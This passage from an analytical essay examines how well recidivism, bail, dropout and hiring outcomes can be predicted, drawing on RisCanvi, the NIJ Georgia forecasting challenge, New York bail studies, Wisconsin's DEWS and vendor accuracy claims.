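| RisCanvi | 84% | 5% | 72% | 55% |
| Points system | 17% | 43% | 65% | 70% |
| Boosted trees | 12% | 47% | 64% | 71% |

The points system matched the boosted trees. Both missed far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi but raised many more false alarms, and RisCanvi would have scored higher on ordinary accuracy.

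Some of that contrast comes from the cut-off, since RisCanvi flagged hardly anyone, but this does not seem to explain all of it. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, these error rates correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 for RisCanvi, 0.79 for the points system and 0.81 for the boosted trees. The new models also had the advantage of much more data. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that used the legal definition of recidivism to label past cases automatically, which gave them 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was built from.

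Singh and Castillo also searched for other points systems that were nearly as accurate and had similar error rates across groups, and found 78. The systems weighted the features very differently, yet any two of them gave a person the same label 91% of the time. But for about 30% of people, at least one system gave a different label from the rest. Most of these people were close to the cut-off, and their label depended on which of the equally good systems the prison service chose. They suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the systems assigns. On the 2019 releases, this policy reduced false alarms to 28% and raised misses to 31%, with a balanced accuracy of 71%.

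### The Georgia forecasting contest

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a much larger comparison in 2021. Its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge used records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Teams received complete records for a random 70% and forecast the probability that each of the others would be arrested again, for any felony or misdemeanour, in the first year after release. NIJ then removed everyone arrested in that year and asked for forecasts of the second year, and later the third, for those who remained.

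The features covered age, sex, race, education, gang membership, the original crime, earlier arrests and convictions, and parole conditions. From the second round, teams also received facts from the supervision period, such as drug tests and days employed. NIJ scored forecasts for men and women separately using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

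The next table compares the winning score for each group, taken from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results*, with two simple forecasts. One gives everyone the average rate for their sex, and the other is the best of NIJ's simple models, which use only age, race and sex. The women's first-year baselines are corrected here because that column in White and colleagues' tables holds the average for men and women combined.

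| Group and year | New arrest | Average for everyone | Age, race and sex | Winner | Winner's R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, year 1 | 31% | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.11 |
| Men, year 2 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.18 |
| Men, year 3 | 21% | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.11 |
| Women, year 1 | 22% | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.10 |
| Women, year 2 | 18% | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.18 |
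| Women, year 3 | 15% | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.11 |

An R² of 0.11 is low. If the winning first-year forecasts for men were calibrated, the average predicted risk was about 39% for men who were arrested again and 28% for men who were not.

The Brier scores fell from year to year, which White and colleagues describe as an improvement in accuracy. Most of the fall comes from the decline in the base rate, because squared error is lower for rarer outcomes even when the predictions are no more informative. R² was almost the same in the third year as in the first.

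The jump in the second year is suspicious because White and colleagues say that the supervision features were averages over all three years. A forecast for year two could therefore draw on facts from year three, some of which may reveal the outcome being forecast. One leading team, IdleSpeculation, tried to recover the numbers from which NIJ had calculated rates such as jobs per year. Because NIJ divided by time on supervision, these rates may contain information about how long supervision lasted, and an arrest can cut it short. NIJ later acknowledged possible "leakiness" in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025). The first-year results avoid this problem because the teams had no supervision data for the people they were forecasting.

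### How far the winners were ahead

White, Rief and colleagues reviewed 25 reports by winning teams. Seventeen teams combined several types of model, and others used a single method such as regression. They conclude that there was no practical difference between the winners, and that simpler models performed about as well as complex ones. This seems fair for the first year, when the winning scores for men ran from 0.1900 to 0.1922, equivalent to an R² of 0.11 to 0.10. It is harder to accept for men in the second year, when the scores ran from 0.154 to 0.169, equivalent to an R² of 0.18 to 0.10, though leaked information may explain part of that gap.

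All of these teams won prizes, so comparing them gives little information about truly simple models. Mohler and Porter (2021) provide a better benchmark in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*. They trained models on 9,000 people using nine features, including age, gang membership and total earlier arrests. Linear regression, logistic regression and boosted trees all had a squared error of 0.192 or 0.193 for the first year, which is an R² of about 0.08. The team that won the first year for both men and women reached an R² of about 0.12 on the two sexes combined.

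The complex models had some predictive skill, removing 12% of the squared error compared with 8% for a plain regression. However, they also used more features and twice as many training cases. The gain was small in absolute terms, with a typical error of about 0.43 for the complex models and 0.44 for the regression.

Data from outside the contest improved predictions only slightly. Seven of the winning teams used neighbourhood data, such as census figures or access to food shops, and most reported small gains. NIJ had merged areas to protect people's privacy, so more precise addresses might have helped more.

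### A fairness prize for flagging nobody

NIJ also offered prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair to Black and white parolees. It scored them by multiplying one minus the Brier score by one minus the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. A false positive was a parolee who had a forecast chance of arrest of 50% or more but no new arrest.

Teams could easily avoid the penalty under this rule by lowering every forecast of 50% or more to 49.99%. With nobody flagged, both false positive rates were zero. Few forecasts had to change, since only about 30% of people had a new arrest in the first year. For example, a model with a Brier score of 0.190 and a gap of two percentage points between the false positive rates has a fairness score of 0.810 × 0.98 = 0.794. If capping the forecasts raises the Brier score to 0.192, the fairness score rises to 0.808.

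Mohler and Porter found that capping did as well as or better than the more sophisticated methods they tried. They used it in their entry for women and placed first, third and second in the three rounds. Wheeler (2022), in *New paper*, describes doing the same and warns that "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for". In *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, he estimates that capping worsened his team's Brier score by only about 0.001 to 0.002.

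Mohler and Porter call such forecasts useless in practice, because a parole office needs to know who is at high risk. The rule also ignored any differences between forecasts below 50%. If an office gave closer supervision to everyone with a forecast above 30%, it could have wrongly flagged far more Black parolees than white ones, and the rule would still not have penalized the forecasts.

### Arrest as a noisy target

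Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so most of these tests use arrests instead. Police fail to catch many offenders, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. So even someone who knew exactly what each person would do couldn't perfectly predict who would be arrested.

Suppose 40% of a group will commit a crime, and police arrest a random 30% of the offenders and nobody else. The best possible forecast of arrest is 30% for every offender and zero for everyone else. This forecast separates offenders from non-offenders perfectly, but when tested against arrests, it has an R² of only 0.20 and an AUC of 0.84.

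Differences in policing between places can also make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. For example, in each of two equally sized districts, half the residents under supervision might be young, with a 40% chance of committing a crime, and half older, with a 20% chance. Police might catch 60% of offenders in the first district and 20% in the second.

| | Chance of crime | Chance of arrest, first district | Chance of arrest, second district | Chance of arrest, both together |
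| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 40% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Older | 20% | 12% | 4% | 8% |

A model that uses age alone ranks everyone correctly by their risk of committing a crime. Adding district raises its R² for arrests from 0.015 to 0.053. But the model then gives older people in the first district a higher predicted risk of arrest (12%) than young people in the second (8%), although the young people are twice as likely to commit a crime. The usual test on held-out data would show an improvement, because the held-out outcomes are also arrests.

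*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the problem of using arrests to measure offending, with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The researchers trained models on later arrests and tested them against simulated offending, because nobody had observed the actual offending. Any estimate of the harm in real data therefore depends on assumptions about how much crime goes unrecorded, and where.

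For these reasons, Singh and Castillo did not use arrests to measure recidivism. Their definition also excluded people who return to prison for a crime committed before their first sentence, which happens when courts are slow. A conviction has at least gone through a court, but the police have to learn of a crime before a court can hear the case, so convictions can reflect some of the same unevenness.

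Supervision also changes the outcome that a model predicts. If a parole office responds to a high score with treatment or help finding work, it may prevent the crime, and a correct forecast will look like a false alarm. If it responds with more checks, it may detect offences it would otherwise have missed, and the score will look more accurate than it was. In the Georgia contest, the time between drug tests was among the most important features in the later years. Officers presumably tested people more often when they were worried about them, so a model with this feature partly predicts arrests from the officers' judgement.

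### Has accuracy risen since?

The results from 2025 and 2026 do not show a general rise in predictive accuracy. Singh and Castillo's models are much better than RisCanvi, but RisCanvi was developed from little data, and the boosted trees did no better than a simple points score. The models' results also cannot be compared directly with those for COMPAS, because the outcome, follow-up period and population all differ.

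Language models have had mixed results. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) directly tests whether a language model's general knowledge about crime helps. The model received the ordinary facts about defendants whom courts had assigned to different judges. Those facts alone predicted very little, and the model's predictions added nothing statistically significant. Under the two-part split of error, this is the expected result if a conventional model has already extracted most of the signal, since knowing more about crime in general does not distinguish between two people with the same record.

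New features are a more promising way to improve prediction. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to turn written exchanges between people in a low-security facility into measurements, and reported that these predicted recidivism well. The other available predictors were few and weak, so the study does not establish that such text would add much to a full criminal record. It does suggest that the usual files lack some information about future offending.

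### What the agreement between methods supports

The evidence that a much better algorithm exists for a fixed set of ordinary criminal-justice features is weak. Regressions, boosted trees and points systems reach similar scores in Florida, Georgia and Catalonia. In Georgia, teams had about 18,000 training cases, far more than in the Fragile Families Challenge, and many combined several models without doing clearly better in the first year. All these methods could still share a large learning error, but it would have to come from patterns that none of them could find in that many cases.

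The agreement on about 65% accuracy in Broward is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy at a single cut-off is a coarse measure, and Lin and colleagues found that ranking improved when models received more facts, even though this measure didn't show it. All the Broward results also come from the same defendants, short list of facts and arrest records, so the methods share the gaps in that data.

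These results do not set an upper limit on how well anyone could predict crime. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the best scores are only lower bounds, in this case on how well arrests or imprisonment can be predicted from particular files. The models' accuracy at predicting offending itself could be higher or lower than the published figures, because random gaps in arrest records make a model look worse than it is and uneven policing can make it look better.

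The agreement also does not show that any tool already in use predicts well. Catalan prisons had used RisCanvi for over 15 years when a points system with the same 43 features outperformed it, mostly because more old cases had been labelled.

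## What weak predictions do when institutions act on them

A score can misjudge many individuals and still improve an institution's decisions, because the decisions it replaces may be worse. The best evidence for this comes from bail hearings. The strongest reason for doubt is that a fairly accurate warning system in Wisconsin's public schools had no clear effect on how many students graduated.

### The New York bail estimate

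In New York City, judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could choose better. They used arrests from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which led to such a decision, and trained boosted trees to predict who would fail to return to court. The model's AUC was only about 0.71, but they estimated that if it had made the decisions, the city could have jailed about 40% fewer people with no rise in crime, by which they mainly meant missed court dates, or jailed the same number with about a quarter fewer missed dates.

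The main difficulty was that nobody knew whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The researchers partly got around this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, since New York assigns cases to judges almost at random within each courtroom and shift. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, and the court has a record of whether each of the 90 released by the lenient judge came to court. Jailing the ten of those 90 that the model rates riskiest would leave 80 released, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model's selections were better than the strict judge's.

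This comparison can only show the effect of jailing more people. To estimate the 40% cut, the researchers also had to simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, and they assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed something in court that made the jailed defendants riskier than those released defendants, the estimate is too high. The gains shrank under pessimistic assumptions about this but did not disappear.

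Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same records to test judges' decisions. The test allowed each judge any view of how bad a missed court date is compared with an unnecessary stay in jail, and any extra information from the courtroom, but some combinations of decisions still can't be justified. For example, a judge might release people in a high-risk group, 40% of whom then miss court, while jailing similar people in a low-risk group, of whom at most 25% could have missed it. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, treating high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike.

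The true share of mistaken judges could be much higher, because the test counts a judge as mistaken only if none of the explanations it allows fits the judge's decisions. The test could also wrongly count a judge as mistaken, because the researchers allowed judges' preferences to vary with the defendant's race and age and the seriousness of the charge, but not with family circumstances, which the data don't record. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may decide differently.

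### What judges do with a score

The 40% estimate assumes that a model makes every decision. In practice, judges see a score and then decide for themselves, and the results have been much less impressive.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. According to the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), a study by Megan Stevenson of more than a million cases found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. Even this effect faded as the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

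Kentucky's judges could already see risk predictions before 2011. The new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with low or moderate predicted risk. Albright found that these recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that judges in New York City, where the 40% estimate came from, do not follow the recommendations of the current release assessment.

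Researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court, being arrested again and being arrested for violence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes the trial as the first of its kind in the field. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the assessment (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the assessment's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

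Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the rate of pretrial misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate expected if the city's algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Of the judges who overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

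The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm had, so they could reduce error that the algorithm could not. The weaker judges also used extra information, but they used it badly. For example, they put too much weight on an out-of-state address, and they jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

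Dane County's judges may have resembled this better group, or the county's tool may have been weaker. An algorithm that beats judges in one place may not beat them in another.

Kentucky achieved a larger change by taking some decisions away from judges. Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. For each additional missed court date, people spent 26 fewer days in jail. The cut is about as large as the one projected for New York, although it is measured in hours rather than people. However, the New York model was supposed to avoid an increase in missed court dates.

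### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. These estimates came from the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used more than 40 features, including test scores, race, family income and school size. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked the estimates for about 215,000 eighth graders against whether they graduated almost five years later.

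| DEWS label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |

Perdomo and colleagues contrast the AUC of 0.80 with the Fragile Families Challenge and argue that dropping out is foreseeable. The two results are more similar than this contrast suggests. The three labels alone correspond to an R² of about 0.12, and more than two thirds of the students labeled high-risk graduated on time.

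The DEWS scores were better at ranking students than at estimating their risk. They consistently understated the chance of graduating, and more so for white students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students around 60%. A counsellor starting with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white students before non-white students at equal risk, although the state had built DEWS partly to reduce racial gaps.

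To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. DEWS labeled students with scores below about 75.5% high-risk and those slightly above moderate-risk. Students within one percentage point of the cut-off were nearly identical, so any jump in the graduation rate there would be an effect of the label and whatever schools did in response. Among 1,888 such students, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

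An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But with so few students near the cut-off, the study could reliably detect only effects of around ten points or more. It also measured only the effect of moving from one label to the next, so it provides little evidence about students far from the cut-off.

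Randomised trials elsewhere have been short. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a warning system. After a year, according to Perdomo and colleagues, these schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. But *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failures also fell in the same trial.

The help students received may have been the weak point. Wisconsin told schools to attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no specific instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. About a third of districts did not log in regularly, though the main analysis excluded districts that never logged in. The unclear result therefore shows that an AUC of 0.80 is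 not enough to establish a benefit, but not that better predictions would also have failed.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local income. The second model gives every student in the same environment the same score. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% each model rated riskiest.

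Of the students chosen using all the features, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen using only facts about their schools and districts. A random group would have had a graduation rate of around 90%. The simple benchmark's group was therefore about 22 points below the random rate, roughly three quarters of the full model's 29-point gap. Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by income and race, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts.

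The researchers conclude that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate by the same amount. This depends on their assumption that help adds the same number of percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, unless that chance is already close to 100%. If help instead prevented a fixed share of dropouts, the full model would prevent about 22% more of them, because 39 of every 100 students it selects would drop out without help, compared with 32 for the school-level model. But the students the school-level model selected had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Nobody can tell which group would benefit more without good evidence of what the help achieves.

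A school-level method also overlooks struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But the method can guide help that no individual score can, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

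The result may not hold in less segregated places. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Inequality between groups in Wisconsin is too high to meet the first condition. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places like New York City.

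### More places or a better model

Suppose a school district has 1,000 new high school students, 200 of whom will drop out without help, and it can tutor 100 students. Its dropout risk score has an AUC of 0.75. Suppose also that the scores of would-be dropouts and other students follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example of violent rearrest, and that a quarter of the would-be dropouts who get tutoring stay in school.

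| How the district fills its places | Places | Would-be dropouts reached | Dropouts prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Score with AUC 0.75 | 100 | 54 | 13 |
| Score with AUC 0.80 | 100 | 63 | 16 |
| Score with AUC 0.75 | 122 | 63 | 16 |
| Score with AUC 0.75 | 200 | 89 | 22 |

Choosing students by the modest score prevents more than twice as many dropouts as choosing them at random. Improving the score would help less. Raising its AUC from 0.75 to 0.80 would be a big step, given that life2vec beat an older neural network by only 0.01 on a similar measure, but the district could get the same benefit by adding 22 places.

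Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied this trade-off in general. They define the prediction-access ratio as the gain from screening slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better:

ratio = (gain from more capacity) / (gain from better prediction)

An agency should add capacity if this ratio is greater than the cost of the extra capacity divided by the cost of the better prediction. Otherwise it should improve the model.

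In their mathematical model, screening one more percentage point of the population usually finds more of the people in need than raising R² by 0.01. This holds, for example, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of the population is in need, and the agency can screen no more people than are in need. Improving prediction helps more when R² is close to zero, because almost any information is useful then. It also helps more when the model is nearly perfect and the agency has exactly enough places for everyone in need, because only the remaining prediction errors keep it from reaching them all.

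Researchers trained a model to predict how long people in Germany would stay unemployed, using records of about 554,000 spells of unemployment. They trained it on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells that began in 2015. Its R² was 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted durations would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% would have found 56%. Finding three quarters of them would have required screening about 40% of all jobseekers. A decision tree small enough to fit on a sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the people in need than the full model.

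The ratio compares a point of capacity with a point of R², so choosing between them requires knowing what each costs. Extra tutors cost money every year, while a better model might be a one-time expense. But if a model is already close to its predictive ceiling, more spending won't improve it without new features, and adding capacity may be the only option left.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), an earlier paper by Perdomo, reaches a similar conclusion about help that benefits nearly everyone, such as vaccinations, cash transfers and tutoring. If most people gain, helping two people is usually better than working hard to identify the one who would gain most. The argument is weaker for interventions that harm many recipients.

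### Knowing who is at risk and knowing what would help

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes predicting an outcome from knowing whether an action would change it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to predict rain, because everyone knows what an umbrella does. Even a perfect forecast would not tell someone whether to pay for a rain dance, because that depends on whether dancing causes rain. Bail decisions are closer to the umbrella case, since a defendant in jail cannot skip a court date. Preventing dropouts requires both predicting which students will leave and knowing what keeps students in school.

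*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) models a practitioner choosing between several actions, each of which changes a different hidden condition, such as a student's grasp of algebra or problems at home. In the model, predicting the outcome leads to the best choice only if a single action is decisive for everyone. Otherwise, measuring the conditions that the actions can change is more useful than even an accurate prediction of the outcome.

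In the tutoring example, suppose half of the would-be dropouts are behind in mathematics and the other half miss school to look after younger siblings. Tutoring helps only the first group, and childcare only the second. If the district chooses between the two at random for each of the 54 would-be dropouts it reaches, it prevents about 7 dropouts instead of 13. Raising the AUC to 0.80 would increase the number prevented to 8. Asking each student why they are struggling would bring the number back to 13 without improving the risk score.

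### Offering help and imposing a penalty

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss their court dates, and a court uses an equally accurate score to choose 100 to jail. It jails 54 people who would have missed court and 46 who would have come. The district made the same number of mistakes, but its 46 students received tutoring they didn't need. This mainly took up tutors' time and places that other students could have used.

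The court's mistakes do far more harm. HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* (2025) reports that people in pretrial detention frequently plead guilty to get out, even when innocent, and that detention often forces them to weigh keeping a job and supporting a family against enduring dangerous jail conditions.

Adding capacity also affects tutoring and jailing differently. Doubling the number of tutoring places helped more students, and the extra students who didn't need it lost little. If the court doubled the number of people it jailed, 64 of the additional 100 people would have come to court anyway. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that wrongly selecting someone does no harm, so their argument for expanding capacity does not apply to penalties.

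Predictions used to offer help can also do harm. Two Wisconsin students wrote in The Markup that the words "high risk" discourage students who receive that label. The DEWS study found no sign that the label lowered graduation rates on average, although its confidence interval includes a drop of up to two percentage points.

The same score can be used to restrict people or to help them. Louisiana uses a moderate TIGER rating to block a prisoner's parole hearing, where a mistake can mean years in prison. It could instead use the rating to give the prisoner priority for drug treatment, where a mistake would waste a place on the programme.

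### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) objects more broadly to systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions, which it calls predictive optimization. Developers justify such systems by promising more accurate, efficient and fair decisions. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven flaws applied to all of them. Because the flaws undercut the developers' promises and are hard to fix by redesigning the systems, the researchers argue that the systems lack a legitimate claim to make these decisions, and that developers should have to prove that using them does no harm.

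One reply is that judges, counsellors and hiring managers also make predictions, often less accurate ones. The next table applies this reply to each of the seven flaws.

| Flaw | Does human judgement share it? |
| --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes, if the person looks only at risk, but people can also ask what would help |
| The recorded outcome differs from what the institution cares about | Partly, since people can consider goals that no record captures |
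| The training data differ from the cases the system will face | Partly, since experience can also be out of date |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Yes, and people are often less accurate |
| Errors affect some groups more, and adjusting the algorithm cannot fully fix this | Yes |
| Letting people challenge decisions reduces the promised savings | Less, since hearings already allow for it |
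| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Yes, as anyone preparing for an interview does |

The reply is strongest on accuracy. Besides their own results, Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode test recommendations made worse hires. In another study they cite, many doctors who departed from guidelines for a heart condition did no better than chance. They also cite evidence on the other side. Doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Radiologists given an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had information about the patient's background.

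The reply is strong in the case of bail. The law requires someone to estimate whether the defendant will return, so if a court rejects the model, a judge makes the prediction instead. Wang and colleagues' objections to the model's accuracy would then apply to many judges as well. But how strong the reply is depends on local evidence, as Dane County shows, and a court that adopts a score still has to let defendants challenge it.

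The reply that a model beats a counsellor's guess is weaker when an institution doesn't have to predict anything about individuals. Wisconsin could have sent money to its five worst-performing high schools. A district could offer tutoring to everyone if it had enough tutors, or hold a lottery among students with similar needs. A model that beats a counsellor's guess may not beat these alternatives, and in Wisconsin ranking schools achieved most of what individual predictions did.

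## Testing vendors' accuracy claims against the limits

An institution that buys a score usually has only the vendor's claim about how well it predicts. Vendors benefit from reporting a high figure, though the figure may still be right. The institution can check it against the contests and validation studies, which show roughly how predictable similar outcomes have been.

### How to check a claim

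1. Write down the task: the outcome, the people, the date on which the tool calculates the score, and the time horizon.
2. Find the base rate, and work out how accurate it would be to predict the commoner outcome for everyone.
3. Convert the claim into an R², so that it can be compared with other results.
4. Compare that R² with the best results for similar outcomes, and with a true ceiling if one exists.
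5. If the claim is much higher, look for an explanation in the test data before crediting the algorithm.

Suppose a vendor claims 90% accuracy in predicting which employees will leave within a year, and a third of employees leave. Someone who knew each employee's exact probability p of leaving would predict the more likely outcome and be wrong with probability m, the smaller of p and 1 − p. No tool can have a lower error rate than the average of m. If the vendor's claim is true, the average of m is therefore at most 0.10.

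The squared error of an exact risk is p(1 − p), which equals m(1 − m). Because this curve bends downwards, its average over all employees cannot be higher than its value at the average m, so it is at most 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Predicting one third for everyone gives a squared error of 0.222. The best possible R² for the task must therefore be at least 1 − 0.09/0.222 = 0.595. For any accuracy a of at least 50% and base rate b, the rule is

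minimum R² = 1 − a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))

| Base rate | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | no minimum | no minimum | 0 |
| 20% | no minimum | 0 | 0.44 |
| 33% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.595 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

If 10% of people have an outcome, a vendor can reach 90% accuracy with no predictive ability by predicting that nobody has it. If one third have it, 90% accuracy requires an R² of at least 0.595, which is higher than for nearly everything in the studies so far. The best R² was 0.19 for school grades, 0.18 for new arrests in Georgia and 0.53 for births. Of the 484 outcomes in the Fragile Families data, the only two known to exceed 0.595 are a teenager's height and whether the caregiver was still married to the child's other parent. Both depend heavily on facts that researchers had already recorded when the child was 9.

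Those results are only lower bounds on achievable accuracy, so a claim above them is doubtful but not refuted. A buyer needs an upper bound to call a claim incompatible with the evidence.

In hiring, noise in supervisors' ratings limits any test's correlation with one supervisor's rating to about 0.81. A vendor's claim of 0.85 is therefore too high, unless the supervisor who gave the ratings also influenced the test scores. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, even a test at the limit would be right only 80% of the time when predicting whether a worker's rating will be above the median. A claim of 90% on that task can't be true, and a test with 60% accuracy would match a typical structured interview.

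### Four published claims

Infinite Campus, which sells record-keeping software to US schools, has published the most detailed claim. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's GRAD score, which runs from 50 for students at high risk of dropping out to 150 for those at low risk. The credit bureau TransUnion sells landlords a score called ResidentScore and has published eviction rates for six bands of it (TransUnion, 2016). Inman's *TransUnion revamps renter screening model* (2019) reports the company's claim for a later version. HireVue's claim about hiring comes from its own study of its automated interviews.

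| Tool | Claim | Outcome and horizon | Tested on | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAD score | AUC of 0.941 | Dropping out, being held back or being removed from school, in the same year or any later one | 3.2 million student-years, from students left out of training | None |
| ResidentScore, 2016 | Eviction rate of 12.3% in the lowest band and 0.2% in the highest | Eviction, no horizon given | Tenants of nearly 200 properties | None |
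| ResidentScore, 2019 | 16% better | Eviction or leaving without paying, within 12 months | Apartment tenancies | Standard credit models |
| HireVue interview score | Correlation of 0.24 | Job performance | 1,124 people at five employers | 0.32 for interviews rated by people |

### The student risk score

Christie and colleagues report enough detail to convert their accuracy claim into an R². About 16% of the student-years had a bad outcome. When the score flagged the riskiest 16%, 72% of those flagged had a bad outcome, and they made up 72% of all bad outcomes. Out of 1,000 student-years, that is 114 correct flags, 44 false alarms and 44 misses. Using the observed rate of bad outcomes in the flagged and unflagged groups as the prediction for each group's members gives an R² of about 0.44.

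For eighth graders alone, the same calculation gives 0.41, and the AUC was 0.921. For the same grade, the Wisconsin warning system that Perdomo and colleagues studied had an R² of about 0.12 and an AUC of 0.80.

Infinite Campus had more detailed records, which may explain part of the gap, but its task was also easier. Wisconsin predicted whether a student would graduate on time almost five years later. Christie and colleagues counted any bad outcome from the current school year onwards, including being held back at the end of that year. Their features covered the same year and included the share of attempted credits the student had earned. A ninth grader who fails most courses often has to repeat the grade, so for that student the share of credits earned is close to a record of the outcome.

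This is a form of leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the features. Christie and colleagues do not report separate results for same-year and later outcomes, so the paper doesn't show how much leakage raised the AUC, but it could be a lot. The overall AUC is an average over the different kinds of bad outcome, weighted by how common each is. If three quarters of the cases were same-year events with an AUC of 0.99, and the rest were later events with Wisconsin's AUC of 0.80, the overall AUC would be 0.94. If only half were same-year events, the same overall AUC would require about 0.89 for later events, which would be impressive. The published AUC was 0.953 for twelfth graders and 0.896 for sixth graders, which is consistent with the prediction horizon having an effect but doesn't show how large it is.

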